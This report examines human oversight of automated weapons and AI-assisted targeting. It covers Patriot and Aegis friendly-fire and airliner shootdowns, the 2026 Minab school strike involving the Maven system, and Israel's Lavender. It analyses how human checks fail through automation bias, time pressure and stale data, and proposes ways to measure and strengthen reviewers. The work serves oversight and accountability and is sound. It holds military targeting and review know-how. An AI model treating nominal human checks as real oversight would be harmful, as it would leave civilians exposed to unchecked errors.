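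In a weapon system, a planted target must never be able to cause a launch, so a separate lock has to block the launch even if the operator approves it. Supervisors should stop planting cases when an attack is likely. Too many planted cases could also destroy trust in good software. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment outside the military, warned participants that the AI might miss easy images, because earlier work had shown that people can overreact to one poor recommendation.

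Rotating operators should help against falling vigilance, and the 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment are a rough guide to when it becomes a concern. But that experiment did not test rotation, and each handover risks losing information about a track. Removing the operator's other tasks has better support, since people who only monitored did well throughout.

Limits on cases per hour are based more on arithmetic than on experiments. Suppose a proper check of a building takes four minutes to study the images, five to obtain a second source and three to decide. One reviewer can then check five buildings an hour, so a staff that wants to check 40 an hour needs eight reviewers. With only two reviewers, the commander can either accept ten buildings an hour or admit that most of the 40 will get a shorter check. The limit works only if cases still unreviewed at the end of the hour count as refusals.

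### Measuring whether the person changes the outcome

Approval rates are easy to collect and easy to misread. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and supervisors also plant 40 errors, which the first two columns of figures leave out:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong targets approved | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses 2% at random | 98% | about 20 | about 1 |
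| Catches 90% of errors and wrongly refuses two correct targets | 98% | 2 | 36 |

A reviewer who approves cases at random can have the same approval rate as a skilled one. Supervisors can tell them apart only by planting errors, because they know the right answers to those cases in advance. An approval rate of 100% over thousands of cases is still a warning that the reviewer may be missing errors, unless the software is nearly perfect.

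Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If supervisors plant only tractors labelled as tanks, a high score doesn't show whether reviewers would notice that a photograph of a barracks is out of date. Supervisors also need to plant attackers labelled as airliners to measure errors of omission. They need to include correct cases that look suspicious to measure wrongful refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get full marks.

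A fuller measure compares the reviewer's first judgement, the machine's answer and the final decision with the truth, if it later becomes known. Supervisors can then count how often the reviewer corrected the machine and how often the reviewer wrongly overruled it. If the two counts are equal, the check takes time without reducing the number of errors, although it may still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are deadlier than the ones it adds.

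Measuring how much of an AI's draft people keep can hide how often they reject its recommendation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant for analysts who investigate alerts about computer intrusions, a civilian task. The analysts deleted the assistant's recommendation in 10 of the 30 cases it judged malicious and in 24 of the 40 it called uncertain. Yet they reused a median of 94.2% of its draft when they rejected the recommendation, compared with 97.2% when they kept it, so the surviving text alone would have suggested that they agreed with nearly everything. The deletions show only that the analysts used their own judgement, not that it was better than the assistant's.

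Interviews are a poor substitute for such records. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights with automation failures and found that the pilots were likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared. An operator may sincerely report checking air traffic control's data when the log shows that nobody opened that screen.

### The objection that the person is there to take the blame

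Critics argue that human checks often exist only on paper and mainly provide someone to blame. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that current military systems nominally keep a human in the loop, but that incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine the human's oversight. An inquiry can still blame a reviewer who had only a few seconds, saw only the machine's own evidence and would have been reprimanded for delay, while the commander who set the pace and the company that wrote the software may escape blame.

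A nominal human check can also protect the software from scrutiny. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that policymakers have given such systems little attention because of a flawed presumption that they preserve human judgement. A designer who expects the operator to catch errors may do less to remove them, so a weak check could make the system more dangerous than an openly automatic one.

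Holding people accountable doesn't seem to make them more vigilant, either. Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Operators who can blame the system may also feel less guilt about a bad decision and take less care over it.

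Defenders of human control can reply that all this is an argument against bad checks. Even Skitka's distracted students resisted about a third of the wrong instructions, and a person with independent data and time to use it can do much better. Removing the operator would also remove the only part of the system that might recognise a situation its designers never imagined. This reply is persuasive where the operator has the means to refuse and tests show that refusals stop errors, but an organisation that keeps the operator and will not run the tests cannot rely on it.

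Responsibility should depend on the same evidence. If the battery's operators catch most planted errors among slow tracks, it is fair to hold them responsible for careless approvals. But if they catch almost none in the seven seconds available against a fast missile, the army should describe that mode as automatic fire, even if there is a veto button. The commander who permitted that mode for that hour and the officials who accepted the system for service would then be responsible for what it hits.

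## Air and missile defence: Patriot, Aegis and the shooting down of airliners

Air-defence crews have shot down airliners, and aircraft from their own side, under rules that put a person in control. In several cases, investigators have established what the crew saw, how long they had to decide and which step failed to catch the error.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator's consent to each shot, while its automatic mode allows only a veto. Hawley complains that the automatic logic, inherited from the Safeguard defence against nuclear missiles, left operators few "decision leverage points" where they could influence the software while it worked. They could stop a shot but had little scope, for example, to tell the software to keep watching one doubtful track while it fired at the clear ones. He also calls the logic "brittle" because it could not reliably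 handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. The army was very pleased with the result and, according to Hawley, then reduced its crews' training and experience. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

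Hawley set out the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 Iraq war, a technical specialist on the army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had access to the wreckage and to witness statements from both countries. The inquiry found this sequence:

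1. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio queries, had a fault. Ground crew had checked it before engine start. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
2. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria covered missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.
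3. The battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew. They sent an IFF query and got no answer.
4. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The crew might have caught the error if they had had a wider view of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's IFF worked. A missile would be unlikely to fly alongside a friendly jet, so seeing the pair might have alerted the crew to their mistake.

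The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. However, the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still respond in that mode, and a power failure might have prevented it from doing so.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove puts the interval from the wrong label to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes. The inquiry's figure is probably the best because the inquiry had access to witnesses. A minute might have been enough for a radio call to the next battery, but ten seconds would have allowed almost no check.

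The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms. They believed the missile was heading for them, so waiting would have meant risking their lives on a suspicion that nothing on the screen supported. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

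The Tornado's crew died even though a person decided to fire. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the shot. The British account, in which a Patriot crew launched the missile, is consistent with this.

### The American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, some units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could check a track again before Patriot fired. This arrangement failed on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier from central Iraq.

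In Hawley's account, interference had produced a false missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the order set off a launch. Near the expected interception point, the missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's aircraft.

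CENTCOM's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs in two respects. In it, a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and reported it to the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery was itself the target. The command post then ordered two missiles launched.

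The two accounts may describe the same order, since ordering the launchers to be made ready had the same effect as ordering them to fire. The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the radars were tracking a real jet or a false object. CENTCOM's summary does not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

Each station's report made the other two more confident, but agreement among the three was weak evidence if they shared a source of error, such as interference between radars or the same classification software. A call to whoever was controlling White's flight would have been an independent check.

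Standby also gave commanders less protection than it seemed to, because the control point depended on everyone knowing that "ready" meant "fire", and the word suggests the opposite. An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, and CENTCOM eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

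### The count and the changes

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. The two mistaken ones killed three people. The other nine were against ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged eight successful and the ninth probably so.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Enemy missiles were so few that these mistakes still made up 18% of all engagements. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a campaign in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.

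The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, first responded to White's death by withdrawing the units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request permission, so the rule practically removed Patriot from the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended, so the rule never caused a missed engagement. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

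*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe that the army added later. Like standby, it prevents automatic launches, but it also requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This would probably have saved White, because no one could have consented by accident while preparing the launchers, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down did consent to the engagement.

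Other changes were meant to help crews decide whether to give that consent. Instructors began to teach crews how to question the system's labels. The army also tested a larger command post, modelled on a warship's combat information centre, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage engagements properly.

These reforms had limited results. In a 2006 test, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, and Hawley reported in 2017 that such incidents continued, especially when a test departed from its script. The army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley also doubted the value of the Pentagon's long-standing demand for "positive human control". No one had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than someone sitting at the console.

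### Aegis and the rules its crews set

The US Navy faces a similar problem at sea with Aegis, the combat system that links the radars, computers and missiles on its cruisers and destroyers. Kahn and colleagues set its functions beside Patriot's:

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The system identifies tracks | Three separate rules, for IFF queries, labels and the removal of false tracks | Automatic identification mode |
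| The system picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| The system fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

The navy calls these rules "doctrines". The crew can activate the three identification rules one at a time or together, and can limit automatic IFF queries to a particular area. Under Auto-Special, the ship fires at any threat that meets parameters set beforehand, so the rule works well only if the crew correctly predicted what would fly past.

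Patriot and Aegis differ less in their equipment than in how the two services use it. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a single track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that their IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also told crews to assume a contact was hostile if they were short of time and could not get the right IFF response. A crew that followed the manual would also have treated the Tornado as hostile, because it gave no IFF response.

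### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the Airbus with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's official investigation, compared the crew's testimony with data Aegis had recorded and found that they conflicted on the most important points. Sailors had told their captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the recordings showed it climbed throughout its flight. A sailor had also reported a military transponder code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, although the airliner sent only a civil code. The sailor had probably left the equipment pointed at the airport and picked up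 a signal from a military aircraft on the ground.

The crew also looked for the flight in a timetable, but it had left 27 minutes late. They sent repeated radio warnings, many on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after learning of a possible threat, while a surface battle continued around him.

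Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The crew expected an attack because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate Stark a year earlier. Once someone had called the aircraft an "F-14", people seem to have interpreted later information to match.

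Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude and transponder data, but people had to interpret them. The system's radar could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter by size. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what Aegis did when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian.

Aegis also made the data hard to use. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so he depended on what others called out, and the investigation led to a recommendation to change the display. Researchers who later re-examined the recordings suggested that track numbers also caused confusion. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and its old number had passed to a different aircraft, so a sailor who entered the old number would have read out the wrong aircraft's altitude. Some of the reports of a descent may therefore have been accurate readings for the other aircraft.

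The captain of the nearby frigate Sides saw the same aircraft on less advanced equipment and judged that it was not a threat, but his assessment did not stop Rogers from firing. A crew could therefore reach the right answer without better equipment, at least when it was not in the middle of a gun battle. The navy responded with a long research programme on decision-making under stress. This was sensible given that finding, though clearer displays would have helped a stressed crew sooner.

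### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American forces in Iraq and prepared for a counterattack. It kept its airspace open to civil traffic, although air traffic controllers had to get military approval before an airliner could start its engines. Flight 752 had this approval when it left Tehran for Kyiv. A few minutes later, an air-defence unit of the Revolutionary Guards shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard.

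Iran's civil aviation investigators described the sequence in their final report of March 2021:

1. The unit had moved during the night, and its crew did not properly realign the radar with north afterwards. Every bearing was wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.
2. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through.
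3. He received no answer, classified the aircraft as a threat and fired. The unit's procedures did not allow him to fire without approval.
4. The target stayed on his screen, and he fired a second missile about half a minute after the first.

The written procedure put a human in the loop and required him to get a superior's approval before firing. If he lost communication, he was to hold fire. But nothing in the equipment enforced that rule. A lock that only the command centre could release would have stopped both missiles, but it would also have left the unit defenceless whenever an enemy jammed its radio.

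Iran's explanation deserves some caution, since the facts about the missile unit come from Iran itself, whose forces shot down the airliner. A Canadian government team, which lacked access to the evidence in Iran, reported in June 2021 that it had found no sign of a premeditated attack. It thought the operator had probably acted on his own, but put much of the blame on senior officials who had kept the airspace open and controlled their missile units poorly. Canada's transport safety officials complained that the Iranian report explained what had happened but not why.

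Three days after the shootdown, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander responsible for the unit, told reporters that the operator had had ten seconds to decide. This widely repeated claim has weaker support, because it comes from a commander defending his own organisation and not from an investigator. If it is true, approval by radio was never realistic, and the unit needed either a much simpler rule or airspace cleared of civilian aircraft.

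### The Gettysburg and the losses of 2026

The US Navy made a similar mistake on 22 December 2024, 36 years after the Vincennes. The cruiser Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both airmen ejected and survived.

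About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that this missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The navy published its investigation in December 2025. It found many failures on the same night:

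- The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening.
- The watch had just changed in the combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.
- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its own helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems too.
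- Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the returning jets appeared as "unknown".

The new watch therefore took the missing IFF reply as evidence about the aircraft, when the cause was a fault in their own equipment. The Patriot crew in Kuwait also received no IFF reply, but in that case the fault was in the aircraft's equipment. An operator who knows that IFF is broken can discount a missing reply, so telling the next watch about the fault would have taken little effort and might have prevented the shot.

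The investigators also criticised the people who could have stopped the engagement. Someone in the air called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the strike group's watch had a veto, but gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Rogers had less time than that for his whole decision. Once the second missile was in the air, the pilot could escape only by luck or by using the afterburners.

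The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it commanded. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of shared training among the causes, along with sailors' failure to challenge the captain forcefully. The investigation found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The navy has since introduced 15 training measures and spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, after finding that the IFF problem also affected other ships.

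On 1 March 2026, American time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. All six crew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed who fired but left the cause to an investigation. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* links the incident to the dangers of AI. CENTCOM's statement does not mention AI or whether a person or a machine chose to fire, so the case cannot yet support an argument about either.

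On 4 December an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes CENTCOM's preliminary assessment that another American aircraft had targeted the jet incorrectly. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and the full investigation is still open.

### Which control points failed

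| Loss | Control point that failed | Change most likely to have helped | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Identification | Narrower missile criteria and a working link to the battalion | Official inquiry |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Arming | A separate, explicit consent to fire | Official inquiry, with conflicting accounts |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Identification | Altitude on the captain's screen and contact with civil controllers | Official inquiry |
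| Flight 752, 2020 | Approval | Closed airspace, or a lock on the launcher | Iranian inquiry, which Canada considers incomplete |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Identification, then the order to cease fire | A handover that included the IFF fault | Official inquiry |
| F-15Es and F-16, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Open investigations |

A rule requiring human consent would have changed little in most of these cases, because people chose to fire at the Tornado, both airliners and the Super Hornet. The 2003 F/A-18 is the one case in which a clearer request for consent would probably have prevented the launch.

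Aegis had the right altitude for Flight 655, so automatic fire might have spared the airliner, depending on the rule the crew had given the system. The airliner came from a military airfield, flew towards the ship and did not respond to its warnings, and an anxious crew might well have written a rule that treated all of this as hostile. Automatic fire would not have saved the Tornado, because Patriot had misidentified it.

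Better information would have helped more often. In each of the five investigated cases, someone else knew or could have found out what the aircraft was: the Tornado's partner, White's controllers, the captain of the Sides, Tehran's air traffic control and the Truman's air wing. That information never reached the person deciding in a form that stopped the shot. Communication links tend to fail during an attack, as they did in Kuwait, Tehran and the Red Sea, so crews need a rule for when that happens. The safest rule near an air route is to stop firing at anything that could be an airliner.

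Keeping airliners away from the missiles protects them without relying on a communications link or anyone's last-minute judgement. This would have been hard to sustain in 1988, because the fighting in the Gulf had gone on for years and airlines needed the route, though a ship's captain could still try to avoid a gun battle underneath it. Iran had an easier choice in 2020, because it expected an American reply within hours and could have grounded civil flights until the morning was over.

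## Reviewing targets proposed by AI: Minab and other strikes

The air-defence crews who shot down airliners had minutes at most to recognise their mistake. American officers choosing targets for the first day of the 2026 war with Iran listed a building in the town of Minab that had become a school, although satellite images had shown the change for years. The officers used a decision-support system, which cannot fire weapons, and people reviewed the list before two missiles hit the school.

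### How software shapes an attack without firing

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Air Force Times reports that Maven shows satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. Its AI includes Anthropic's Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

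A target passes through such a system roughly as follows:

1. The software collects sensor data and records about a place, including what earlier analysts decided it was.
2. The software proposes the place as a target, or an analyst enters it.
3. The software ranks it against other candidates by how well an attack would serve the commander's aims.
4. Staff review the leading candidates, and commanders approve some of them.
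5. Planners turn the approved targets into orders for individual units.

Pentagon policy requires people to select every target (Defense One, 2026), but the ranking influences which candidates they look at. Suppose a system multiplies a target's military value, from 0 to 100, by the probability that the military still uses it. A naval headquarters worth 80 scores 76 if the software puts that probability at 0.95. If the software lowered the probability to 0.6 because the evidence was ten years old, the score would fall to 48, perhaps too low for the first day's list. A setting for how much to discount old evidence, which no commander has seen, could therefore determine whether a missile hits the building on the first day. Maven may rank targets quite differently.

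A combined display can also hide the fact that a map label, a written summary and a recommended weapon all come from one old database entry.

### The strike on the school

American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began at about 9.45 a.m. on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day there. The provincial governor said the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school came an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey building and its grounds.

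Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, while The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* gives 156, including 120 children. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media later counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Iranian officials had earlier given 168 as the total, so state media may have mistaken that total for the number of children.

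The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections. The fullest account of its findings comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed officials involved in the investigation. They described many small failures that added up, rather than one catastrophic decision.

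The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the main American database still classified it as a Guards facility. Satellite images showed the school and the base as one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In December 2025, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard, according to *CNN*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of an investigation by the American broadcaster.

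In 2019, almost seven years before the strike, an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The information never reached the people choosing targets.

According to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and playground that were visible in 2018. The image may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show them. Or officials may have seen a walled yard and interpreted it as military because the database listed the site that way. In that case, a newer image alone might not have corrected the error.

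The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN's investigation, reports that analysts could not update every record in time, so they began with mobile and high-threat targets. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old.

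That order made sense for avoiding missed engagements, because a mobile launcher can kill Americans within the hour. But many of the fixed sites left until last were the easiest to postpone.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and the team at CENTCOM, which ran the war, went from ten people to one. The cuts also removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets, according to the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on civilian harm war in Iran* (2026). Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine, and they included mapping where civilians were. It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school, since a specialist who started from the same classification might have accepted it too.

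### Where the accounts conflict

Bloomberg's sources think that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. If that happened here, the staff resembled the students in Skitka's automation-bias experiments who thought their aid had taken over the monitoring.

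CNN's sources, however, say the Pentagon's targeting system did warn that some records were out of date, and that a senior officer had to sign off before staff could add a target with an outdated record to the list. They say senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway, for "expediency". The two accounts could both be true if the warnings appeared in software other than Maven, or if the people relying on Maven never saw them.

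Investigators need to find out whether staff never received a warning or commanders dismissed the warnings in a hurry, because the remedies differ. A new warning could help in the first case, but in the second, commanders could dismiss it too.

In a third account, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without verifying it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, an old classification would explain only part of the error, because the staff also needed to know who was inside that morning.

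Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, told Congress in May that the school was on an active Guards cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. An active base there could explain why the area was on the target list, but not why the missiles hit the school. The UN mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school itself. If so, the missiles were accurate and the target information was wrong.

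None of these accounts establishes that AI chose the school. The site entered Maven with its old classification, alongside other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The New Indian Express, which reviewed the reporting, concludes that several stages of human and technological review failed to correct the same wrong assumption, and that confidence in it stayed high throughout. Each extra reviewer therefore added little, as with the invented battery's two operators when both watch the same false radar track.

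The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that American forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The US government rejects the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) disputes the mission's legal reasoning. The mission acknowledged that the United States had not answered its questions and that it lacked a full account of the internal investigation. If CNN's sources are right that commanders overrode warnings about old data, the finding of recklessness is easier to defend.

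### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

If a proper review takes three analysts an hour each, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day takes 3,000 analyst-hours, or 375 people working eight-hour shifts. A staff of 60 reviewers has 480 hours a day. If three analysts still review every target, each has less than ten minutes per target.

One civilian-harm specialist reviewing all 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would have had 29 seconds for each. The former team of ten, splitting the list, would have had just under five minutes. Restoring the team would have been enough only if its members had started days earlier or limited their review to the riskiest sites, such as buildings in towns.

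A staff can do most of this work before a war, because buildings do not move. Six or seven people could complete the same 3,000 hours in 60 working days. The analysts working on Iran had thousands of records to update just before the attack, which was impossible in the time they had.

The work continues after the first day. By 11 March, CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. Reviewing that many at three analyst-hours each would occupy more than 170 people every day. The three hours is an assumption, and a desert runway may need much less time and a block of flats more.

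### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's campaign in Gaza raised the same problem earlier. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects. A related system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

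The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed staff to rely on its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At three analyst-hours each, the same list would take 111,000 hours. If the error rate in the sample applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. Checking a person's sex would catch only the women among the 3,700 and would miss male police and men who shared a militant's name, both of which the officers reported as errors.

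The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. Both accounts may be partly true, because the army was describing what its rules required and the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of the war. The officers were anonymous, but logs of how long each review lasted would do much to settle the dispute.

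Lavender and the Minab database were wrong in different ways. Lavender reportedly inferred a label from patterns in data about a person, such as their contacts. At Minab, people had supplied the label, which was presumably correct at first but went out of date. Reviewers may catch a bad inference by spending longer on the same file, but they need new information to catch an outdated label.

The Israeli sample suggests a way to test any target list with relatively little work. Before the war with Iran, analysts could have drawn 100 of 1,000 fixed targets at random and spent 300 hours checking them thoroughly. If 50 of the 1,000 had become civilian sites, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been less than 1%. If only ten had, the chance of missing them all would have been about 35%. Such a sample can therefore reveal that a list has many errors, but finding none does not prove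 that the list is free of them. Even when the error rate is known, the commander must still decide whether it is tolerable. According to the Israeli officers, the army knew of the 10% error rate and went ahead.

### A review that could have removed the school

**An expiry date.** Each target should have a date after which staff cannot put it on a strike list until someone confirms it again. Take an invented country where 0.5% of military buildings pass to civilian use each year. After one year, about five of 1,000 records are wrong, and after ten years about 49. The right period depends on how quickly the target can change. These invented limits show the idea:

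| Target | Confirmation expires after |
|---|---|
| Mobile launcher | 30 minutes |
| Barracks or headquarters in a town | 30 days |
| Military runway | 1 year |

The expiry period should run from the date of the evidence, not the date when someone last edited the record. Otherwise, correcting the spelling of "Minab" would make a ten-year-old classification look new. The system should also lock an expired target, not just display a warning. If senior officers can override the lock, they should have to do so one target at a time and give a written reason for each, so that a single signature cannot unlock 300 targets.

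Reviewing each of 1,000 buildings every 30 days would take about 100 analyst-hours a day, or 12 to 13 people. That is a real expense in peacetime, when most of the targets will never be attacked. A military that cannot afford it can keep fewer targets on its list.

Another analyst should search independently for signs of civilian use, starting with only the coordinates and the question of what people do in the building. An analyst who knows that the database lists a naval headquarters may mistake a playground for a parade ground. The search should cover commercial satellite images, public maps, local websites and the notes in other intelligence systems. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* points out that media and other organisations promptly verified after the strike that the school was separate from the base. Much of the evidence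 was therefore publicly available, though searching for a school is much easier once a strike on one has been reported.

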